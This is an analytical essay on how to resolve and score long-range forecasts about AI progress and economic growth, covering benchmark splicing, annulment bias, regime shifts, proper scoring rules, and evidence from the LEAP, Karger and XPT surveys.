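LEAP avoids many of these problems by letting people judge the outcome. One of its questions is whether the average panelist will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, based on a written description of each scenario. The average expert gives 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Another question is whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists by the definition above.

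A panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw. Even if METR's suite is gone and every 2025 benchmark is forgotten by 2040, panelists can still compare what AI does with the three descriptions. Polling them is inexpensive, and a vote gives a result as long as there is a panel.

But the forecaster then has to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will meet the AGI definition by 2045. They think there is a 60% chance that most panelists would say so if it did, and no chance that most would say so if it didn't. Their forecast should be 54%, which is 36 percentage points below their estimate for the technology itself. A reader who confuses the two will think the person is much less confident in AI progress than they are.

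The Forecasting Research Institute ties its definition to how well professionals performed in 2025, so that the standard doesn't rise as professionals start using AI themselves. The 2025 standard will be hard to apply, because nobody has recorded how well a 90th-percentile architect worked that year, and panelists in 2045 will have to rely on memory or guesswork. The cost condition can also become stricter over time. If AI pushes down wages, five times the cost of human labour becomes a smaller sum, and the same system at the same price may stop qualifying.

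Changes in a panel's membership can also change how a question resolves. Imagine a panel, half computer scientists and half economists, in which 60% of the computer scientists and 36% of the economists think AGI exists. The overall share is 48%, so the answer is no. If economists leave until computer scientists make up two-thirds of the panel, the share rises to 52% and the answer changes, although nobody has changed their mind. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between kinds of expert in LEAP's first three waves, so this imbalance would matter little today. A bigger risk is that people who stay on a panel about AI for decades differ from those who lose interest. The institute can check for this by comparing the whole panel's answers with those of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the 2025 and 2026 versions of a question about AI's impact. Hardly anyone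 from the original panel will be left by 2099, so the criteria should specify who may replace members who leave.

### Fallback sources and splicing

The easiest fix is to name a second source in advance. One question in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert judgement was whether various countries would deploy nuclear or biological weapons within 10 or 25 years "according to the CIA Factbook". The CIA stopped publishing the Factbook in February 2026, the year in which the study's last forecasts fall due. The question could have included a fallback such as "or, if that has ceased publication, the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute".

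A fallback source has to measure the same thing as the source it replaces, and AI sources often don't. Suppose a question relies on METR's time horizon and falls back on the AI companies' own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, at a time when METR's suite had put leading models above ten hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. If the question switched sources, the measured horizon would therefore lose most of its length, even if AI's ability had not changed.

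Splicing deals with this by rescaling. If both series cover the same period or the same models, the scorer divides the new figures by the ratio between the two:

value on the old scale = new value ÷ (new ÷ old, where both exist).

METR's change of task suite in January shows why the ratio for converting scores between suites needs to be chosen beforehand. Suppose a question asked whether a model would pass ten hours on the old suite, and a later model scores 12 hours on the new one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.11 times as long on the new suite as on the old, and dividing by that ratio gives 10.8 hours, so the question resolves yes. GPT-5's ratio of 1.55 gives 7.7 hours, so it resolves no. The geometric mean over five recent models, 1.23, gives 9.8 hours, which narrowly resolves no. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old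 ones, so the overlap needed for splicing may also shrink with time. Benchmark maintainers can help by running the same models on both versions before retiring the old one.

### Adjudicators

Resolution criteria can fail in ways nobody anticipated, and someone then has to decide how the question resolves. One XPT question depends on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, which makes him its adjudicator. Relying on one person is workable for 2030 but reckless for 2060, when he would be 87. An organisation with a rule for appointing successors is safer. The adjudicator should not see the forecasts or the forecasters' names before ruling, and should publish reasons so that later rulings can be consistent with earlier ones.

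An adjudicator with inside access can answer questions that no public source covers, but outsiders have to take the answer on trust. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Naam, it estimated that the company's internal capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who lost a bet because of this assessment would have little basis for an appeal.

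### Annulment

If no repair works, the scorer can annul the question, so nobody receives a score for it. Scorers usually do the same with a conditional forecast whose condition fails. If annulment happens at random, the only loss is information, but it is a more serious problem if annulment is more likely under one outcome than the other.

An AI benchmark is most likely to stop working when AI progresses quickly, so annulling questions about broken benchmarks mainly removes ones that would have resolved as yes. Suppose there are 100 independent questions, each asking whether AI will pass a different test by 2035, and each with a true probability of 40%. AI passes 40 of the tests, but it does so well on 30 of them that they no longer give usable scores, and the organisers annul those questions. The 60 tests that AI failed still work, so 70 questions remain, and only 10 of them resolve as yes.

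| Treatment of the 30 broken tests | Brier score for always saying 40% | Brier score for always saying 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Count as yes | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Count as no | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who says 15% looks much better after annulment, and the one who said 40% was right. If forecasters see this coming, the rule also stops being proper. Write a₁ for the chance of annulment when the event happens and a₀ for the chance when it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

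q(1 − a₁) / [q(1 − a₁) + (1 − q)(1 − a₀)]

which equals q, for any q between 0 and 1, only if a₁ = a₀. Here a₁ is 75% and a₀ is zero, so the best report is 14%. The bias can also run the other way. If a question about a company's AI products becomes void when the company goes bankrupt, annulment mostly removes cases in which AI disappointed.

Scorers can reduce the problem by writing the grounds for annulment before the forecasts come in and by reporting how many questions they annulled. They can also compute the scores twice, counting the annulled questions once as yes and once as no. In the example, the two sets of scores rank the forecasters differently, so we can't tell who forecast better without further evidence about the broken tests.

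### Scoring against several readings

A less wasteful option is to keep the disputed question, score the forecast under each possible reading, and average the scores using weights the organisers choose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they might put 70% on METR's standard rule, 20% on discarding the cheating attempts and 10% on counting them as successes. If the value for the last reading is taken as 270 hours, the forecast with a median of 16 hours has an average CRPS of 0.90 and the 64-hour forecast has 1.56. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the averages are 1.47 and 1.18, so the 64-hour forecast scores better.

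The same method works for yes-or-no questions. If readings with a total weight of 30% put the horizon above 24 hours, a forecast of p that it would exceed 24 hours scores

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest at 30%. Forecasters who know the weights can therefore still do no better than report honestly, as long as they average their beliefs about each reading with those weights. Organisers who set the weights after the results are in can pick the winner, so the weights, or at least the name of the person who will set them without seeing the forecasts, belong in the original criteria.

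## Scoring across a regime shift

Good resolution criteria settle what will count as growth in 2050, but the process that produces growth may change before then. A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the outcomes, after which old averages and trends mislead. In the simplest case, growth in any year is

growth = average + surprise.

A large shock moves growth far from its average rate in one year without changing that average, as when the 2020 pandemic cut output and growth later returned to roughly its usual rate. A gradual trend moves the average growth rate a little every year, as an ageing population does. In a regime shift, the average moves to a new level and stays there. Forecasters should keep the old average after a shock but discard most of their old data after a regime shift. In the first unusual year, they can't tell which has happened.

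Changes in measurement can also look like regime shifts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* tests several models of US growth and finds that the simpler ones produced much more uncertain forecasts after the Bureau of Economic Analysis overhauled its figures in 1992 and 1996.

### US share valuations

Forecasters of US stock returns have been arguing for thirty years about whether the normal cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) is still its long-run average of 17 or has risen to about 28, its average since 1995.

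Suppose the ratio stands at 25. A forecaster who expects it to fall to 17 over ten years subtracts 3.8 percentage points a year from the expected return. If the average has moved to 28 and the ratio rises to meet it instead, valuations add 1.1 points a year. The forecast is then about 5 points a year too low, even if the forecaster was right about dividends and earnings.

Masturzo tracks the average gap between his firm's ten-year forecasts (mostly simulated) and actual returns across 18 assets. The gap was over 6 percentage points for forecasts from 1990, whose decade ended near the peak of the dot-com boom. Since then it has ranged from 1 to 3 points, and it has trended upward over the past 25 years, which he attributes partly to rising valuations. He thinks valuations are unlikely to keep rising as they have, though he doesn't claim that the valuation ratio will go back to 17.

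A regime shift would produce errors that persist this long, but so would a very long boom, and the three or so separate decades since 1995 are too few to tell the two apart. Property shares raise a further difficulty because the index now includes data centres and phone towers as well as houses, offices and shops. Masturzo expects valuations in the newer sectors to return to normal faster, so a rule he estimated on the old index may not suit the new one.

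### Finding a break in the data

The simplest response is to use a rolling window, which averages only recent data, such as the last 30 years. If the typical ratio moved from 17 to 28 twenty years ago, a 30-year window averages 24.3 and a 100-year window averages 19.2. The shorter window adapts faster, but it is noisier and makes it more likely that a long boom will look like a lasting shift.

A break test estimates when a change happened. The researcher splits the record at each possible date, compares the averages on either side, and keeps the date with the largest difference relative to the noise. Searching many dates makes a large difference more likely by chance, so the difference has to be about 3 standard errors, instead of the usual 2, to count as a break. Researchers also commonly exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the record, where one side would have too few observations,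 so in a century of data they would not consider a break in the last 15 years.

A rough calculation shows how long detection takes. If the old average is known exactly, yearly surprises are independent with standard deviation σ, and the average moves by δ, the difference reaches 3 standard errors after about

k = (3σ/δ)² years.

The earlier examples assumed that decade-average growth has a standard deviation of 1 point, which implies about 3.2 points for single years. The test would then need about 90 years of data to have roughly an even chance of detecting a rise in average growth from 2% to 3%, about 23 years for a rise to 4%, and less than two for a rise to 10%. An AI boom on the scale some researchers expect would therefore be obvious soon after it began, while a doubling of growth could stay in dispute for a generation.

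In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) found that the average ratio of dividends to prices in the US shifted in the early 1990s, and perhaps in the 1950s as well. They adjusted for this by measuring each year's ratio against the average for its own period instead of the whole record. With hindsight, the adjusted ratio predicted returns well and consistently. Forecasters working in real time would have gained much less from the adjustment, mainly because they could not have known the size of the shift, even if they had guessed its date.

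A shift can also change which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster is clearly more accurate for fifteen years and the other is clearly more accurate for the next fifteen. Their average scores may be equal, although at no time were they equally good. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, devised a test for this. Let d be the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one outcome. For each window of m consecutive outcomes, they compute

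F = Σd / (σ√m)

where the sum runs over the window and σ² is the variance of the differences, adjusted for correlation over time. If the largest F in either direction exceeds a critical value, one forecaster was better for at least part of the record. With windows covering 30% of the record, that value is about 3.0, compared with 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level.

The test needs dozens of outcomes, so it suits quarterly growth forecasts or frequent questions about AI benchmarks. A record of four separate decades is far too short. The test also cannot show who will be more accurate after the next shift, which is what the finance ministry wants to know.

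### Two centuries of growth as a baseline

The obvious baseline for forecasting growth in a rich country is the historical average. It would have been hard to beat over the past two centuries, but it cannot predict a break in the trend. If advanced AI changes how economies grow, the baseline's record of accuracy will have come from a process that no longer exists.

Suppose Forecaster A expects decade-average growth to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, written N(2, 1). Forecaster B assigns 90% probability to the same distribution and 10% to an AI boom, N(10, 4), where 4 is again the standard deviation.

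| Growth | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.92 | −1.02 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 3% | −1.42 | −1.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 5% | −5.42 | −4.76 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| 10% | −32.9 | −4.6 | 7.44 | 6.31 |

In an ordinary decade of 2% growth, B does worse by about 0.10 on the log score (where higher is better) and 0.08 on the CRPS (where lower is better). If growth is 10%, B does better by about 28 on the log score and 1.1 on the CRPS. At 3%, the two rules rank the forecasters differently.

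The scoring rule determines how likely a boom must be for B to score better on average. Suppose growth in each decade is either 2% or 10%. On the log score, B gains as much from one boom as it loses over about 280 ordinary decades, so it scores better if the chance of a boom is above 0.4%. On the CRPS, one boom offsets only 13 ordinary decades, so the chance must be above 7%.

The gap of 28 comes almost entirely from the thin tail of A's normal distribution, which A may never have thought about. With a standard deviation of 1, the distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome eight standard deviations away, so the gap amounts to odds of about two trillion to one. If A had put just 0.1% on B's boom scenario, the gap at 10% growth would have fallen from 28 to 4.6. That change would hardly have affected A's CRPS, and it would have worsened A's log score by 0.001 in an ordinary decade.

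In their survey, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth and fitted a normal distribution to each person's answers. The fitted curves are a reasonable way to describe the responses, but log scores computed from them after a boom would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of a normal distribution. The pinball loss avoids this problem by scoring the three stated quantiles directly. A scorer who wants to use the log score can ask forecasters for the probability that growth will exceed 5%, which makes them think about the tail themselves.

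The CRPS has the opposite weakness. It depends on how far the probability was from the outcome, and 90% of B's probability was as far away as A's. When the boom comes, B's score is therefore only 15% better, even though B warned of a boom and A dismissed it. A ministry that mainly wants to know who took the possibility seriously would learn more from the log score.

We can't tell from history which of them is right, either. If every decade had a 10% chance of a boom, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 decades, so two centuries without one are only moderate evidence against B. B also may not think that earlier decades had the same chance of a boom, since none of them had advanced AI.

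### The forecaster's dilemma

If a boom arrives, newspapers will look for the people who predicted it, and some of them will have predicted one every year. Sebastian Lerch and three co-authors call this the forecaster's dilemma. When people judge forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting extremes becomes a worthwhile strategy.

The simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* draws 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 from a partly predictable process. A "perfect" forecaster makes the best use of the available information, and an "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average CRPS is 0.46 and the extremist's is 2.05. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96. This reversal happens when outcomes are hard to predict, as in macroeconomics, but not when forecasters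 have very good information.

The same thing happens with real forecasts of US growth. Lerch and his co-authors compared a simple model with one that lets its coefficients and volatility drift over time, which should help when the economy is changing. From 1985 to mid-2011, the flexible model forecast the current quarter better, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. In quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simple model looked slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. Scoring only the high-inflation quarters even made all four models they tested look worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead.

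Scoring only the decades in which growth exceeds 5% makes a proper rule improper. Someone who agrees with B thinks this has about a 9% chance of happening, but their best report puts 100% above 5%, because probability placed anywhere else can never improve the score. Grouping cases by the forecast instead avoids this problem. For example, a scorer could take every forecast that gave a boom more than a 20% chance and count how many booms followed.

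To emphasize the extremes without this problem, a scorer can use the threshold-weighted CRPS,

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where the weight w(x) might be 1 above 5% growth and 0 below. This version asks "will growth be below x?" only for values of x above 5%. It stays proper because the weight depends on the question and not on the outcome. Ordinary decades still count, since a forecaster who gave a high probability to growth above 5% was wrong about those questions.

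To see the difference, add Forecaster C, who is certain of a boom and always forecasts N(10, 4).

| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% | Average with one boom in ten decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.03 | 4.31 | 0.46 |
| C | 3.14 | 0.92 | 2.92 |

C scores best by a wide margin during the boom. Over all ten decades, C scores by far the worst, and B scores slightly better than A.

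Weighting a score towards extreme outcomes adds no information about extremes that nobody has observed. In every decade without a boom, the threshold-weighted score favours whoever gave a boom the lowest probability. In one simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, extreme outcomes were more common than a normal distribution implies. As the threshold moved further out, tests favoured the better forecast less often and the one that understated the extremes more often. Weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at distinguishing between forecasters. The weighted score is therefore mainly useful alongside an ordinary score, to show how forecasters did on the outcomes a ministry cares about.

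### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked separately whether AI will advance and what it would do to the economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part may be unusual. Reweighting the economists by experience and region had little effect on the main results.

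Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each to be the closest match. The descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not firms have adopted it.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
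| Moderate | Does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driverless taxis go anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finishes years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

They then forecast average US growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first overall and then assuming each scenario. The median overall forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% or 2.5% in every group, but the groups differed more on 2045–2049.

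| Group | Median probability of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | Growth in 2045–2049, if rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists' median growth forecast in the rapid scenario is 3.5%, even though AI in that scenario outperforms people at most work. Karger and colleagues report that the economists gave several reasons: electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars will slow growth. Those who forecast the highest growth more often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. The researchers concede that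 respondents may have relied too much on the historical data displayed beside each question.

A rise in economic growth from 2% to 3.5% would be large for a rich country, but a break test would need about 40 years to detect it, by the calculation above.

Karger and colleagues also asked why economists disagree. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and imagined drawing a scenario, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution. The variance of that growth rate has four parts.

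| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists disagree more than 50 times as much about growth within a scenario as about how likely the scenarios are, so Karger and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mainly about the economics.

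Some of this gap comes from the method. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about growth. The economists' medians for 2025–2029 are 2.0% and 2.6% respectively, so this probably accounts for only 1 or 2% of the total variance. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Their written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the description assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

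A more important limitation is that the result depends on who took part. If every economist expects rapid AI to add only about 1 percentage point to growth, disagreement about the chance of rapid AI can't change their growth forecasts much. An example in the survey's appendix shows the opposite pattern. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within them only 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect growth of 10% or more, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

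### Scoring the scenario and the conditional forecast

A forecaster can be right about AI and wrong about the economy, or the reverse, and a single score for the growth forecast would hide this. The log score separates the two exactly. The probability of a scenario and a growth rate together is the probability of the scenario times the probability of that growth rate given the scenario, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

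total log score = log P(scenario) + log f(growth given scenario).

Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario 14% and forecasts growth of N(3.5, 2.3) if it happens, close to the survey's results for economists. An AI researcher gives it 50% and forecasts N(10, 4). In 2030 the panel picks the rapid scenario, and growth in 2045–2049 is 5%.

| Log score | Economist | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
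| Scenario, scored in 2030 | −1.97 | −0.69 |
| Growth given the scenario, scored in 2050 | −1.96 | −3.09 |
| Total | −3.93 | −3.78 |

The total scores are nearly equal, but the separate scores favour the researcher by 3.6 to 1 on AI and the economist by 3.1 to 1 on growth. A ministry could then take its view of AI from the researcher and its view of the economy from the economist. It also gets the AI score twenty years before the growth score.

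If forecasters can't influence whether a condition holds, an honest conditional forecast gives them the best expected score, even when it is scored only if the condition holds. They know the condition when they make the forecast and state their beliefs about the world in which it holds. This differs from the forecaster's dilemma, in which people forecast all possible outcomes and the scorer then ignores most of them.

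Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. The economists gave, on average, an 86% chance that the rapid scenario won't happen, in which case the survey's most interesting growth forecasts would never be scored. Conditional forecasts also don't measure the effect of AI. Karger and colleagues note that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so a forecaster could correctly predict high growth in the rapid scenario for reasons that have little to do with AI.

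### When the condition fails

AI forecasts often assume that development continues at full speed. On that assumption, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030. Suppose a leading laboratory pauses training for six months in 2028 over a safety problem, and the milestone hasn't been reached by 2030. The forecaster could say the assumption failed, while a critic could say the pause made no difference.

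A clear condition would have prevented the argument over whether a pause voids the forecast. For example, the forecast might apply only if none of five named laboratories suspends training of its largest models for more than 60 days in total before 2030, as counted by a named person. If forecasters can decide afterwards whether the condition held, they can escape any bad score. Scorers could instead extend the deadline by the time lost to a brief pause, but only if the original question allows it.

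Voiding the forecast still leaves nothing to score, so the question should also ask what happens if there is a pause, and how likely one is. Suppose the forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance at full speed and 10% with a pause, and gives full speed a 70% chance. The overall forecast is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

The laboratories paused, so the 60% forecast, which was conditional on full speed, is void. The other three forecasts can be scored now that the deadline has been missed. Their Brier scores are 0.49 for the 70% chance of full speed, 0.01 for the 10% chance given a pause, and 0.20 for the overall 45%. The forecaster misjudged whether the laboratories would continue at full speed, but correctly expected that a pause would make meeting the deadline unlikely.

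A harder problem is that laboratories are more likely to pause when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 if nobody intervenes. When it is on course to do so, laboratories become alarmed and pause half the time, which delays the milestone past 2030. Otherwise they never pause. Out of 100 cases, AI reaches the milestone without a pause in 20, laboratories pause in 20, and AI is not on course to reach it in the other 60. Among the 80 cases without a pause, AI reaches the milestone in only 25%.

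A forecaster should therefore say 25% when the question is "given that nobody pauses" and 40% when it is "if nobody were allowed to pause". Scorers can check only the first answer, using the cases in which no laboratory paused. The second also depends on what would have happened in the other cases if laboratories had not paused, which nobody will find out.

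## Short-run accuracy as evidence about long-run forecasts

The finance ministry can't wait until 2050, but it can check how its two forecasters did on questions that have already resolved. Suppose the AI researcher who expects 10% growth beat the economist on fifty questions about AI in 2025. The ministry might argue:

1. The researcher was accurate on questions that have resolved.
2. Those questions draw on the same knowledge as the forecast for 2050.
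3. So the researcher's forecast for 2050 deserves more weight.

How much more weight depends on luck and on how well skill carries over. Let w be the share of the variance in short-run scores that comes from skill (the same w that shrinks scores towards the group mean). Let c be the correlation between people's skill on short-run and long-run questions. If everything is normally distributed, someone whose short-run score is z standard deviations better than average has an expected long-run skill of

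c × √w × z

standard deviations above average. For a forecaster who is two standard deviations ahead, with w at 0.44 and c at 0.5, this comes to 0.66. If c is only 0.1, it comes to 0.13, and the ministry should treat the forecaster as roughly average. Asking more short-run questions raises w but does nothing for c.

### What old forecasts can teach

The direct way to estimate c is to find people who made both short-run and long-run forecasts decades ago and score them on both. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser searched for such evidence for Open Philanthropy and found very little.

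The old forecasts were often vague or hard to check, and they rarely came with a stated level of confidence. If half of someone's predictions came true, their calibration was excellent if they had been 50% sure of each and terrible if they had been 90% sure. Most exercises also had no baseline, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been hard. Incentives for accuracy were weak, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts. Where one method looked better than another, the lack of a randomized trial made it hard to say why. His last reason was that the old exercises might differ too much from the forecasts his employer makes when it awards grants.

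Open Philanthropy funded a new study of old forecasts. The study treated each forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which produced odd verdicts in many cases.

Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems, but at the time it included little evidence on long horizons. Most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, looked one to six months ahead. His earlier study of expert judgement included questions of up to 25 years, but the results he published in 2005 mostly went no further than five. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy in those results fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed from the common claim that they show it reaching chance after five years.

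### Nuclear weapons and borders

More of the long-range forecasts Tetlock collected have since reached their end dates. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

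A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. On border changes over only five years, the score was 0.86. The topic mattered more than the horizon, at least in this comparison.

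The specialists' lead over generalists on nuclear weapons grew as the horizon lengthened, and accuracy fell faster with the horizon on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. So a ministry could check whether specialists beat generalists on short-run questions about a topic before it relies on them for the long run.

*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key points, while border disputes are not. But comparing two topics can't show that technical difficulty explains the difference between them, so it doesn't justify concluding that AI capability resembles nuclear proliferation and growth resembles border disputes.

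A high AUC is also easier to get than it looks because AUC, like a rank correlation, measures only the order of the forecasts. Suppose one country in twenty acquires nuclear weapons, and a forecaster gives that country 60% and all the others 40%. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the Brier score is 0.16, far worse than the 0.05 anyone could get by giving every country 5%.

Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The follow-up attributes the high scores to some mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. The results also depend on a few events. The experts' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. Growth in rich countries has been slow-moving for two centuries as well, but the economist and the AI researcher disagree about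 whether that will last.

### Accuracy by horizon

On PredictionBook, a public forecasting site where hobbyists record their own predictions, accuracy increases with the forecast horizon, although one might expect it to decline.

| Time until resolution | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
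| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Lower scores are better, so forecasts made more than five years ahead look the most accurate. The fourth column gives the score people would expect if their stated probabilities were right, which is p(1 − p) averaged over their forecasts. This expected score falls with horizon at almost the same rate as the actual score, because people gave more extreme probabilities on the long questions. Those questions were probably easier. A typical short question might be about a close election, and a typical long one about whether some unlikely technology will exist by a certain year.

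Comparing different questions at different horizons is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of the horizon. A better method is to compare forecasts of the same event made at several dates before it resolves. The Good Judgment Project data that Open Philanthropy reproduces allow this comparison for horizons of about a year. At 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but extending a one-year curve to 25 years is mostly guesswork.

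### Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT put short-run and long-run questions to the same people, partly to find out whether those who were more accurate on the short-run questions held particular beliefs about the long run. The 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

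Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants didn't beat either of two simple baselines, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities. Anyone who expects little change will score well on such questions, so they are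 a poor test of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world.

The AI questions had more surprising answers. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Odds in favour of the experts |
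|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single independent outcome, the odds in favour of the experts are closer to 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four. Multiplying the four odds gives about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the results were independent.

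On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have known more about AI, or specialists may be optimistic about their own field, and that optimism happened to be right about AI and wrong about climate technology.

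The institute then compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about long-run risks. For every risk it looked at, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run risk estimates are more credible.

This result is fairly weak. If skill accounted for only 7% of the variance in short-run scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.11, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 169 people. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that people who forecast the short run accurately tend to hold a certain view of the long run, not that the view is correct.

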